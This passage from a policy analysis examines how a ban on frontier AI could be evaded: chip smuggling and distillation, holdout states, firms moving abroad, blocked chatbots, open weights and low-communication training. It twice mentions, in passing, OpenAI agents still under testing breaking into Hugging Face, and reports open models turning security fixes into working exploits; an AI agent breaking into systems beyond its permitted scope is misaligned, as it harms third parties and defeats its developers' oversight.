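Distillation is harder to measure than smuggling because no physical goods cross a border. A company can count suspicious accounts and the questions they send, but those counts indicate only the scale of the attempt, not how much it improved the other model. A Chinese model may also resemble an American one because it learned from the American model's text that ordinary users posted online.

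Distillation mainly helps a holdout catch up. The holdout can copy skills from an existing model, but it would need its own research and large training runs to go much further. If a ban stopped American companies from building stronger models, foreign developers would soon have little left to copy. Distillation would be a greater danger under a law that let American companies keep improving their models and selling access to them.

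A state could also try to obtain a model's weights. The January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule created an export-control category for the weights of certain advanced models, but the government never enforced the rule, and in November BIS formally removed most of it, including that category. A government that wanted to keep finished models away from holdouts would have to write a new control.

### The bills before Congress

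Three bills would tighten these controls. Each deals with a different part of the problem:

| Bill | Main provisions | Progress before December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act (H.R. 3447) | Location checks on advanced chips; manufacturers must report suspected diversion | House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March |
| AI OVERWATCH Act (H.R. 6875) | Licences for advanced chips, a ban on selling the strongest to countries of concern, and a power for Congress to block a licence | The same committee approved it by 42 votes to 2 in January |
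| MATCH Act (S. 4281, H.R. 8170) | Restrictions on chipmaking equipment for China, with pressure on allies to adopt them | Introduced in April |

The AI OVERWATCH Act, sponsored by Representative Brian Mast, would give Congress a power over chip exports similar to its existing power to vote to stop a foreign arms sale, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). The latest version would also permanently ban China from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely, which would give the aim of the November rule a firmer legal basis.

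The MATCH Act may matter most in the long run, since it would slow China's own chip production. It covers deep ultraviolet lithography machines and etching tools, and applies to named Chinese companies and their affiliates rather than to individual factories. Allies would have 150 days to adopt similar restrictions, after which the United States would apply its own rules to foreign equipment that contains American technology. The Netherlands and Japan, whose companies make much of this equipment, might resent the threat, and a ban would need their goodwill on other matters.

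None of the three bills had become law by early December. The Senate's draft of the annual defence bill included all of them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), but negotiators still had to settle a final text with the House. Senator Pete Ricketts cited Nvidia's relationship with Megaspeed as a reason to act. The White House had suggested changes to two of the bills without endorsing either.

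Congress was still considering the measures on 3 December, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI gave at least a couple of them up to a 65% chance of passing. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution thought President Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defence bill because he wants the bill's military spending.

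### Who could hold out

The United States would be the most capable holdout. Its companies design most of the leading AI chips and build most of the strongest models, and no group of other countries could easily cut it off. An international ban that the United States did not join would leave most frontier development untouched.

China comes next. Epoch AI's figures imply that it had the equivalent of about 2 million H100s at the end of 2025, around 9% of the world's AI computing power. It has plenty of electricity and many of the world's best AI researchers. Scher and colleagues put the leading Chinese company only about six months behind the American frontier, a much smaller gap than the difference in computing power would suggest. Distillation, published research and efficient methods may have helped narrow it.

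China has 2 million H100-equivalents, more than 60 times the number needed to complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in 100 days. Ending all chip sales to China now would slow the growth of that stock and make broken chips harder to replace, but it couldn't stop China from training a frontier model. A ban that has to include China will therefore depend on the Chinese government agreeing to it, or at least having its own reasons to stop.

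The Gulf states are in a weaker position. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have money and cheap energy, and both are building very large AI data centres. But they rely on American chips and foreign researchers, so Washington could restrict them by refusing further export licences. This would be less effective once the data centres were full of chips, because a government can seize chips on its own territory, whoever owns them. A Gulf state could then have a large cluster even if it never received another delivery. The same risk applies to Malaysia and other countries that host foreign data centres, though a small trading nation would have a lot to lose by seizing the chips.

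Russia, Iran and North Korea might have the strongest motives to refuse. The United States already embargoes exports of advanced chips to all three, and none has an industry that could make replacements. They would also find it harder to smuggle chips on the scale seen in China, because they lack a comparable technology sector to buy and install them. A government that made it a priority might still obtain a few tens of thousands of chips, and under a strict compute limit that could be enough.

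Every country on this list except the United States and, increasingly, China faces the same obstacle, which is that a small number of factories, above all TSMC's in Taiwan, produce virtually all high-end AI chips. A few companies make the high-bandwidth memory the chips need, and one makes the most advanced lithography machines. Governments that controlled these companies could deny new chips to a holdout without sending inspectors there. Barnett thinks tracking new production is considerably easier than finding chips already sold.

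This advantage could end in several ways. China might learn to mass-produce competitive chips and sell them to other holdouts, which would do more damage than supplying only itself. A country that hosts a key supplier might refuse to join, or a war over Taiwan might destroy the factories that make the system controllable. Someone might invent a way to make AI chips without enormous factories, although Barnett considers this unlikely soon because new manufacturing processes have taken decades to mature.

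If governments lose their leverage over countries that refuse to comply, they will most likely lose it gradually. Chip makers sell more AI hardware to more countries every year, and a ban on new sales wouldn't remove what they have already delivered. Barnett thinks diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force, might be enough to manage a few states that refuse to comply, but only while they hold too few chips to matter. An export control adopted in 2027 would therefore restrain more potential holdouts than the same control adopted in 2032.

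## Companies that move or restructure

Without resorting to smuggling, a company that wants to keep developing AI after its home country bans it can build its data centres abroad, move its headquarters and staff, redesign a project to fit just under the legal limit, keep a model for its own use, stop selling in the country that objects, or break the law and pay the fine. All but the last may be legal unless the legislature has anticipated them.

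No frontier developer has faced a ban yet, so the best evidence of how one would respond comes from milder restrictions: local refusals of data centres, European product law and Chinese controls on technology.

### Where refused data centres went

Fortune's *Communities are blocking billions in data centers* (2026) reports that local opposition blocked or stalled at least 48 American projects worth $156 billion in 2025. The figure comes from Data Center Watch, a research initiative that tracks these disputes. Its *Q1 2026* counted another 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter, and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports 45 more, worth $68 billion, in the second.

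It is much harder to find out where these projects went. Professor Aldrich says in Northeastern University's *Economist Snapshot* that developers who meet organised resistance "don't stop building: They relocate". The available counts can't properly test this claim, because they record where a project failed and treat a similar proposal nearby as a new project. In 2024 a developer called Tract withdrew a $14 billion project in Arizona after residents objected. By August it had announced a similar one in the same area with the mayor's support. Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed* still lists the original project as blocked, and that project makes up more than three quarters of the $18 billion in the category. The consultancy Exponent (2025) noted that several large projects on the list were similar cases.

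Other projects seem to have ended for good. Near Atlanta, a developer gave up on a data centre and now plans to build homes on the site, according to WSB-TV's *Developer abandons data center plan in metro Atlanta city* (2026). In Virginia, two companies abandoned a plan for 37 data centres beside the Manassas battlefield after a court ruled that the county had given too little notice of its rezoning vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Developer Drops Plans to Build World's Largest Data Center Campus* (2026). The companies may still build the same capacity elsewhere.

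Some developers stay despite local opposition. In Saline, Michigan, construction of a $16 billion data centre began weeks after residents had voted against it. TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* reports that AI firms are suing over refusals.

Developers have had plenty of other places to go. The research firm Heatmap Pro counted 25 projects cancelled in 2025, which would have drawn at least 4.7 gigawatts, while forecasters expect American data centres to need 106 gigawatts by 2035, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back*. Sometimes a developer can even stay in the same county. Campaigners at Hagerstown Rapid Response (2026) complain in *Washington County Just Admitted Its Data Center Moratorium Is Bullshit* that the Maryland county's moratorium doesn't apply inside its nine towns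 and cities. But developers are starting to have fewer options, as Loudoun County in Virginia, the country's data-centre capital, paused new projects for 12 months in November, according to Cornfield (2026), in *Virginia’s Loudoun County Pauses Data Centers Building for 12 Months*.

Singapore is a clearer example of projects crossing a border. It stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and has rationed them since it lifted the moratorium in 2022. The ratings agency S&P attributes the data centre boom in Johor, the Malaysian state next door, to spillover demand from Singapore, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia data centre boom enters 'reset mode' as resource, funding realities bite*. Another agency, Fitch, puts planned capacity at 207 megawatts in Singapore and 2,486 in Malaysia, according to The Independent Singapore's *Singapore's limited data centre capacity could drive more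 demand to Johor*. JPMorgan's figure for Malaysia is nearly 13,000 megawatts, presumably because it includes projects at an earlier stage. Malaysian data centres drew about 850 megawatts in 2025.

The moratorium can't explain all of this growth. Gupta reports in *Malaysia’s data centre pipeline beats neighbours, but Singapore will keep premium status* that construction costs about $7 million per megawatt in Malaysia and $12 million in Singapore, so some developers would have chosen Johor even without the moratorium.

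The data centres then met opposition across the border too. Johor has had Malaysia's first protests against them, and the state has banned two categories of facility that use a lot of water, according to Khaleej Times' *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026). Johor rejected up to 30% of new applications in 2025, though The Business Times' *Johor data centres hit ‘time to power’ bottleneck* attributes this to poor planning and delays with grid connections.

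An AI developer that moves would spend less on the building than on the chips. At Malaysian prices, a 42-megawatt site for 30,000 H100s would cost roughly $300 million, and the chips would cost a little under $1 billion. The delay could matter more than the expense. S&P says Malaysia can approve a power supply in as little as 12 months, while JPMorgan expects a site to wait about three years for electricity. A company facing a one-year pause would probably wait it out or rent existing capacity. A permanent ban would give it a much stronger reason to build abroad. Training is the easiest work to move because the site doesn't have to be near customers.

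Controls on chips can close this route, and the export clause in S. 4214 is meant to do so. The export rule of November 2026 leaves it open because it lets American companies send advanced chips to their own sites in Malaysia and several other countries without a licence. That exemption makes sense in a policy aimed at China, but it would be a large loophole in a ban aimed at American developers.

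### Manus and the limits of a new address

A company that owns no data centres can move much faster. Manus is an AI agent, a program that browses the internet and writes reports on a user's behalf. Butterfly Effect, the start-up behind it, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan until the summer of 2025, when it rebranded Manus as a Singapore company and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that the company kept only core technical staff and stopped serving Chinese users. On 29 December, Meta announced that it was buying the company for about $2 billion.

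Investors use the term "Singapore-washing" for moving a company to Singapore. *Meta Thought It Had a $2 Billion Deal for AI Startup Manus* (Small, 2026) explains that founders hoped a Singapore address would keep both Beijing and Washington from interfering.

Beijing investigated whether Meta's acquisition of Manus had broken China's export and technology transfer laws. On 27 April 2026, China's top economic planning body prohibited the acquisition and ordered the companies to undo it, which they did. Manus said in August that it would become independent again, and in September that it had done so under its founding team. Tencent, a Chinese internet company, had been in talks to become its largest shareholder, according to The Standard's *AI startup Manus to resume independent operations as deal with Meta unwinds*. By October, *Manus returns to China's AI agent race with US$500 million reset*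 (Yu, 2026) was describing it as a competitor in China again.

China undid Meta's purchase of Manus, a Singapore company, which is a long reach for a national law. It may have been able to do so partly because Meta earns a good deal from Chinese companies that advertise abroad. But China acted against the sale, months after Manus had moved to Singapore, and might have left the company alone there if Manus had never looked for an American buyer. The case is better evidence that a government can stop a rival from buying a company than that it can stop the company from leaving.

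A ban could copy China's method and forbid developers to transfer models, code and know-how abroad without permission, wherever they are now based. American law has two other precedents. Since October 2022 the Commerce Department has required American citizens and residents to get a licence before supporting advanced chipmaking in China, wherever they work. And if an American company reincorporates abroad but its old shareholders still own at least 80% of it, the tax code generally treats it as American. An AI ban with similar clauses would still cover American engineers who work abroad and companies that reincorporate there under mostly the same owners. Engineers could escape it by emigrating and changing citizenship, but few would do so quickly.

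### Staying just under the limit

In November 2024 the developer DC Blox withdrew plans for a data centre of up to 195,000 square feet in Henrico County, Virginia. Three months later it proposed a data centre a third of that size on a part of the same site that needed no rezoning. This was legal and gave the neighbours some of what they wanted.

Other companies have used procedural rules to their advantage. Google withdrew a project in Indiana minutes before the council was due to vote, which let it apply again after three months instead of the year required after a refusal. Officials in Pittsylvania County, Virginia, blocked this tactic by refusing to let a developer withdraw its project and then rejecting it. *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers* (Gutierrez, 2026), a consultancy's study of 46 contested projects, describes both cases. In 20 of the 46 projects, the developer withdrew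 before any vote.

A limit on power or compute can be easy to avoid if it is close to what a company already wanted to build. New York's pause starts at 50 megawatts, and a 49-megawatt site could hold about 35,000 H100s, enough to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in under three months. Similarly, a developer planning a run of 1.05 × 10²⁵ operations would lose very little by stopping at 9.9 × 10²⁴ to stay under a limit of 10²⁵. But a company used to runs of 10²⁶ operations would have to cut their compute by 99% to get below a limit of 10²⁴, a serious loss however it restructured.

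Splitting a project is the more serious problem, since a company could divide a training run or a business into parts that each fall below the legal threshold. Existing laws partly address this. California's revenue test counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates as well as its own. The EU lets the Commission designate a model as a systemic risk even if its developer used fewer than 10²⁵ operations to train it. Regulators enforcing a ban would need a similar power, because a company can redesign its project faster than a legislature can change a threshold.

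### Leaving a market

Companies have repeatedly released AI products late in the European Union, or withheld them altogether:

| Product | Released elsewhere | Released in the EU | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | Privacy regulators |
| Meta's Llama 3.2 models that handle images | September 2024 | Withheld by licence at launch | Uncertainty over data rules |
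| Apple Intelligence on the iPhone | October 2024 | Spring 2025 | Competition law |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | No specific law named |

These delays show that companies will go a few months without European customers to avoid a legal risk. They came before August 2025, when the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply, so they can't show how companies respond to that law. The companies kept training models during the delays, so although Europeans worried about privacy got some protection, the delays did nothing for anyone worried about what a developer might create.

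The AI Act also binds foreign companies that sell models in Europe and requires them to appoint a representative there. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model, require safety measures, and restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

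These powers are too new to judge by their results. The Commission opened proceedings against Apple under another recent law, the Digital Markets Act, and fined it €500 million about 13 months later, in April 2025. A contested case under the AI Act could easily take as long.

Some companies might decide to break the rules and pay the fines, as with the daily fines in S. 2938. For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, the maximum European fine would be $600 million, or about 11 days' revenue. California's fines stop at $1 million per violation, which a large developer would hardly notice. Losing the European market would hurt a company more, and unlike a single fine, the loss would continue for as long as the company refused to comply. A fine might deter better if it rose with each day of violation or took away everything the company had earned from the model.

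The leverage depends on the company wanting to sell something. A developer could train a powerful model and use it only for its own research. The AI Act's preamble says that the duties on models should not apply to purely internal uses, as long as they don't support a product for others or affect people's rights. Internal use can still be dangerous, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face were ones that OpenAI was still testing. California requires large developers to report to the state on catastrophic risks from internal use but doesn't forbid it.

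Keeping a model private is expensive because a frontier developer needs customers or patient investors to pay for the next one. A company might still do it for a year or two if it expected the model to speed up its research enough. A ban can prevent this only by forbidding the training itself, as the Sanders-Casar pause would.

A country or bloc with a large market could also try to restrict training abroad by refusing all of a company's products if it trained a forbidden model anywhere. The EU has taken a step in this direction with its 2024 regulation on forced labour, which will bar products made with forced labour in any country. Refusing all of a company's products would go further and would surely provoke a trade dispute. The threat might work on Google or Microsoft, which sell many other things in Europe, but it would have no effect on a military laboratory or a start-up with no European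 customers.

### Ships and satellites

A data centre at sea or in orbit is still subject to national law. On the high seas, a ship is subject to the law of the state whose flag it flies. Within 200 nautical miles of a coast, the coastal state has jurisdiction over fixed installations used for economic purposes. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 leaves a satellite under the jurisdiction of the state that registered it, and requires states to authorise and supervise what their companies do in space.

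The undersea and orbital projects so far are small. Microsoft ran 864 servers on the seabed off Scotland from 2018 to 2020 and later dropped the idea. A Chinese undersea project near Shanghai has a planned capacity of 24 megawatts, about half of what 30,000 H100s would need, and is subject to Chinese law. In November 2025 Starcloud, an American start-up, launched a satellite carrying a single H100. Google plans to launch two prototype satellites in early 2027.

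In January 2026 SpaceX asked the US Federal Communications Commission for permission to launch up to a million satellites that would work as data centres. A government would still have considerable control over them, as the need for permission shows. American companies also need a licence to launch from anywhere in the world, and SpaceX needs radio frequencies, chips and ground stations.

Engineering is likely to be the tighter limit for some years. A 42-megawatt cluster would need several hundred times the power that the International Space Station's original solar arrays produced, and huge radiators to get rid of the heat. Nobody could hide such a structure from other governments' telescopes.

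A ship is the more plausible gap, because its owner could register it in a state that has no AI law, and other states generally may not board a foreign ship on the high seas without the flag state's consent. A ban could address this by binding the owner and crew as well as the vessel, and by treating the delivery of chips to a ship as an export. The ship would also need tens of megawatts of power and regular supplies, which would give port states some leverage. If a company could find a willing host government, a building on land would be cheaper and easier to run.

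### Whether a frontier company would leave

Threats to leave are common and easy to make. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might stop operating in the EU if it couldn't comply with the AI Act. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave. Elon Musk did move the headquarters of SpaceX and X from California to Texas, but both companies kept their American customers and investors and remained subject to American courts.

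Leaving the United States would be much harder. A developer would need a country with spare electricity, favorable laws and enough strength to resist American pressure. The US government could refuse to license chip exports to the company, bar American funds from investing in it and forbid American cloud companies to serve it. Many of its researchers would stay behind, especially if working for the new company were a crime at home. Government contracts would do less to keep a developer in the country. The Pentagon awarded four leading developers contracts worth up to $200 million each in July 2025, which is little compared with the cost of computing.

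These ties are most effective at preventing a sudden departure by a single company. They weaken if a rich government offers to replace the capital and already has the chips. They also weaken as American companies put more of their own computing power abroad. A developer with a large site in the Gulf could shift its training there by sending code and data over a cable, without moving its headquarters or requesting more chips.

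A ban limited to American soil would leave that option open. Legislators could close it by forbidding American companies, and any subsidiary they control, to train above the limit anywhere in the world. To continue, a company would then have to give up its American owners, staff and assets as well as its buildings. Few would survive that as frontier developers unless a foreign state took them over, in which case the main problem would be a holdout state.

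## Individuals, blocked services and downloadable models

Using a banned AI system at home takes far less than moving a company abroad to escape a ban, which requires buildings, staff and a host government. Some people would try to reach a blocked service, such as a foreign chatbot. Others would download a model's weights and run them privately, or retrain the model to do something its developer never intended.

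A government has to control each of these acts at a different point. A chatbot runs on its owner's computers, so a government can order the owner to turn away local customers, or order app stores and internet providers to block it. A downloaded model works without any contact with its developer, so a government has to act against whoever publishes or hosts the weights, preferably before anyone copies them. People modify models on their own computers or rented ones, so a government can act only against them or the company renting out the machine. Volunteers might also try to train a new model by pooling their machines.

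### Italy's month without ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, because it saw no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train ChatGPT. OpenAI cut off Italian users and restored access about four weeks later, after responding to the authority's concerns.

Because the block was sudden, economists could compare Italians with neighbours who still had ChatGPT. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, followed more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in Italy, Austria and France. In the first two working days of the block, Italian programmers who listed an employer or other organisation became about 50% less likely to release a version of their software. This effect then disappeared, and the block had no measured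 effect on programmers without an affiliation.

Few programmers release software on any given day, so the 50% fall amounts to only about a dozen fewer Italians a day doing so. Broader measures of the same programmers' output showed no clear change.

The economists Kreitmeir and Raschky have since replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which used data on over 36,000 programmers, added Spain to the comparison and found no significant effect on overall output. Less experienced programmers became about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days after the block, perhaps because ChatGPT had been giving them code with faults they couldn't recognise. *Beyond Code* (2025), by contrast, estimates that productivity in Italy fell by 8.7% just after the block. These results are too mixed to show more than that any loss was probably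 small or brief.

The evidence of evasion is more consistent. The 2023 paper found that Google searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points on the first working day and by an average of about 21 points over the whole week. Google's scale runs from 0 to 100 and is specific to each country. Use of the hardest-to-block part of Tor, a volunteer-run network that hides where its users are, rose by about a tenth. *Beyond Code* also found a rise in VPN searches, which ended when the block did.

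These figures don't measure how many people reached ChatGPT, because they cover everyone online and people who searched may not have connected. Kreitmeir and Raschky add that many employers forbid such tools on their devices and networks, so the block was probably more effective in offices than at home.

The Italian authority wanted OpenAI to change how it handled data. It didn't need to stop every user, because losing a market of almost 60 million people gave the company a good reason to cooperate. The same kind of block would be much less useful against a chatbot that could help someone build a weapon, because the few people determined to use it that way would be the most likely to get around the block.

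### DeepSeek, and American chatbots in China

In January 2025 the same authority ordered DeepSeek to stop handling Italians' data, and its app disappeared from Italian app stores. In February DeepSeek withdrew the app from South Korean stores at the urging of that country's privacy regulator, but people who had already installed it could keep using it. The app returned to the stores in April. Australia and Taiwan banned DeepSeek from government devices, which is easier to enforce because the government controls the devices.

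DeepSeek had also published the weights of its R1 model, and by the end of January Microsoft was offering R1 from its own data centres. This was a reasonable outcome for a regulator worried about personal data going to China, but one worried about what the model could do would have gained almost nothing by blocking the app.

The Chinese government blocks ChatGPT, and the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic refuse to serve customers in China. Honglin Bao, Mengyi Sun and Misha Teplitskiy searched scientific preprints for words that early versions of ChatGPT overused. They estimated that in 2023 scientists in countries without legal access to ChatGPT, including China, used it more than scientists elsewhere. Scientists who have to publish in English had an unusually strong reason to seek it out, so the result may not hold for the general public.

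American developers' complaints about distillation also suggest that some Chinese companies get access on a large scale. A provider can check where its customers are and how they pay, but it can't easily tell whether a customer abroad is reselling access.

### Why nobody can recall published weights

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists what a developer gives up by publishing a model's weights. With a closed model, the developer can watch for misuse, improve the safeguards, ban users or withdraw the model. After publication, the developer permanently loses all these options because other people have copies on private machines that nobody monitors. They can also remove the safeguards from their copies.

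Model weights released to a limited group can quickly become public. In February 2023 Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them online. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but the weights kept circulating. Barnett thinks authorities might be able to stop weights from spreading while only a limited group has them, a period that lasted about a week for LLaMA.

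The largest open models still need powerful hardware. Holding one terabyte of uncompressed weights would take 13 H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. Few individuals own that many, but a small company could rent them. Smaller models run on ordinary equipment. *Small models, big threats* (2026) points out that many advanced models can run on MacBook laptops, which American export controls don't restrict. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an estimate that the cost of running a system as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024.

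### When a banned capability becomes downloadable

Epoch AI compared the best open and closed models on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, using an index that combines many tests. On average, the open models lagged by four months. Epoch AI counts an open model as caught up if its score is not significantly worse than the closed model's. Requiring a higher score would increase the lag to six months.

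The real lag may be longer. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers concentrate on the public ones. Leading companies also do not release some of their most capable models. Interconnects, a newsletter that covers open models, adds that the index tests models with simple, standard tools instead of the coding software that developers train them to use.

AISI reported in July 2026 that open models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones in hacking skills, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, matched a closed model from February on short tasks and one from the previous November in longer simulated attacks on computer networks.

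That gap may be widening again. In April, two closed models made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever measured, and AISI cautions that it can't predict from its result whether open models will make similar jumps. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. When the two institutes later tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, it beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put open models 6 to 7 months behind closed ones in hacking skills.

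In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the world's best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the lag in practical use might be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests. This is Epoch AI's latest estimate for home computers, and it may be out of date.

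Suppose that an American company releases a closed model with a new and dangerous capability on 1 January 2027, and the United States bans the capability the same day. If past lags continued, downloadable equivalents would appear on these dates:

| Downloadable equivalent | Lag | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| Large open model, general abilities | 4 to 6 months | May to July 2027 |
| Large open model, hacking skills | 4 to 7 months | May to August 2027 |
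| Small open model on one gaming card | 6 to 12 months | July 2027 to January 2028 |

The main assumption behind these dates is that developers outside the United States will keep training models and publishing the weights. If every country adopted the ban and every developer obeyed it, there would be no open equivalent unless someone leaked the original model. The leading open models now come mostly from Chinese companies, which may not always want to give them away. Alibaba has published the weights of many models, but it offers Qwen 3.6 Plus only through its own service.

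The dates are also right only if these developers could catch up as quickly without American help. If the ban took the original model off the market, they could no longer distil it and would probably take longer. An average lag across many tests may also be a poor guide to a single capability, which could spread in weeks if it depends on a simple trick but take much longer to reproduce if it needs a secret method or a huge amount of computing.

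### What the law can do about downloads

The pause in the Sanders-Casar bill would not cover many open models, because it starts at 10²⁵ training operations. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, one of the leading open models of January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and DeepSeek-V3.2 took 4.2 × 10²⁴. People could still publish, download and modify models of this size during the pause, unless the bill's rules on dangerous capabilities applied to those models.

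A law that dealt directly with open weights could ban developers from publishing dangerous models or make them pay for the harm those models cause. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower capability level than a closed one, because a well-resourced user could make it more capable after release. That seems right, but the publisher would have to predict what strangers will do with the model.

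Holding a model's publisher liable would be hard. The victim of a cyberattack would have to prove that the attacker used that model, and the publisher would reply that a different one would have worked just as well. An American court would also struggle to collect damages from a Chinese company without American assets. A ban on publication is simpler to apply to American companies, but it is also hard to enforce against foreign ones.

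American policy has so far mostly left open models alone. In 2024 the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights and advised the government to monitor them, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's newer voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models doesn't cover open ones.

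The evidence has changed since 2024. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that an open model, GLM-5.3, had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before users received the fixes.

Restricting open models would also have drawbacks. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that countries too poor to train their own models can adapt open ones, though it accepts that these benefits can't be separated from the risks. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a group that studies AI risk, told The Next Web that this claim is overstated, because criminals can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

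Websites that host model weights are easier to find than the people who download them. A law could require a site to remove a banned model after receiving a notice, as American copyright law encourages sites to do with pirated films. Section 230, a federal statute, protects websites from most civil claims over what their users post, but not from federal criminal law, so Congress would have to create either a new crime or an exception to Section 230. Copies would remain on foreign sites and private disks.

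Companies that rent out AI chips may be a better target, at least for the largest models, which few people can run at home. This advantage will shrink as smaller models improve.

Criminal penalties for downloading are the bluntest of these tools. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban imports of AI technology from China. Read literally, it would have made downloading DeepSeek's weights a crime, punishable by up to 20 years in prison if wilful. The Sanders-Casar bill would punish people who acquire a superintelligence, a much narrower offence.

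A government could prosecute only a small fraction of the people who downloaded a popular model, and many of them would be hobbyists or researchers. Anyone planning a serious cyberattack already risks prison, so an extra offence would do little to deter them. The penalty would deter companies more effectively, because they have assets to lose and employees who might report them.

### Whether publishing weights is free speech

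In the early 1990s the US government classed strong encryption software as a munition and treated posting it online as an export that required a licence. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, sued in 1995 for the right to publish an encryption program he had written. Four years later a federal appeals panel ruled in his favour. It held that programmers use source code, the human-readable form of a program, to express ideas, and that the government could not give officials such broad power to refuse permission to publish it.

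The ruling never became binding precedent, because the court agreed to rehear the case and the government relaxed its rules before a second decision. In 2000, in a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger, another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but it left open whether national security could justify the restrictions.

Opponents of a ban on open weights can argue that model weights are also information and that researchers publish them to share what they have learned. By this argument, if officials can't require a licence for an encryption program, they can't require one for a file of numbers.

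The usual reply is that the judges protected source code because people read and write it. Nobody can read a trillion weights and learn an idea from them, although researchers study weights with software. Weights are closer to a program's machine-readable form than to its source code, and the judges in Bernstein's case declined to decide whether the First Amendment protects that form.

Courts have also allowed limits on code because of what it does. In 2001 an appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs was speech, but still upheld an order barring a hacker magazine from posting it. A narrow ban on publishing dangerous model weights would have a fair chance of surviving on similar grounds. Courts would be more likely to strike down a licensing system that left permission to publish to an official's judgement.

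American courts are most hostile to laws that stop publication in advance. Controlling open weights would require that kind of law, because a penalty after release can't bring the copies back. In 1979 a federal judge did stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case months later when similar material appeared elsewhere. Restricting large training runs would avoid most of this legal objection, because running 30,000 chips for three months is much harder to describe as speech.

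## Training on scattered machines and with less computing power

Large training runs would be harder to restrict if developers could train a model across many small sites connected over the internet, or if better methods let them use far fewer chips. Scattered training already works, but the largest public runs of this kind have used hundreds of times less compute than frontier models. Better methods are the bigger problem for a ban that has to last for years, because they let developers train more capable models without exceeding a compute threshold.

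### Why developers keep chips close together

Developers train a large model quickly by running many copies of it at once. Each copy processes a different batch of text and calculates the gradient, a list of how every weight should change to reduce the copy's errors. The copies then exchange gradients, average them and make the same adjustment. No copy can start the next step until the exchange is over.

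For a model with 72 billion weights, at two bytes each, the gradient exchanged at each training step is 144 gigabytes. A link of one gigabit per second, which is fast for a home or a small office, would take about 19 minutes to carry it. A 400-gigabit link in a data centre takes about three seconds. A training run can easily have 100,000 steps, so the exchanges alone would take more than three and a half years over the slower link.

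Jaime Sevilla worked out a more extreme case in Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). Training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, this way would take about 5,000 years at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second.

Large models also don't fit on one chip, so developers split each copy across several. These chips have to exchange intermediate results during every step, which requires even faster links. Scattered training is therefore simplest when each site has enough memory for the whole model, and some regulators' best options depend on this.

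### How DiLoCo reduces the traffic

Engineers can't do much about the speed of the internet, but they can exchange less data. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, described a method that lets sites train alone for hundreds of steps at a time. The name is short for "distributed low-communication" training. One round goes like this:

1. Every site starts with the same weights, θ.
2. Site *i* trains its own copy for *H* steps on its own share of the data, without contacting the others, and ends with weights θᵢ.
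3. The site sends only its net change, Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ.
4. The sites, or a central server, average the changes from all *k* sites: Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₖ) / *k*.
5. An "outer optimiser" treats this average as if it were one big gradient and uses it to update the shared weights: θ_new = OuterOpt(θ, Δ). The next round starts from θ_new.

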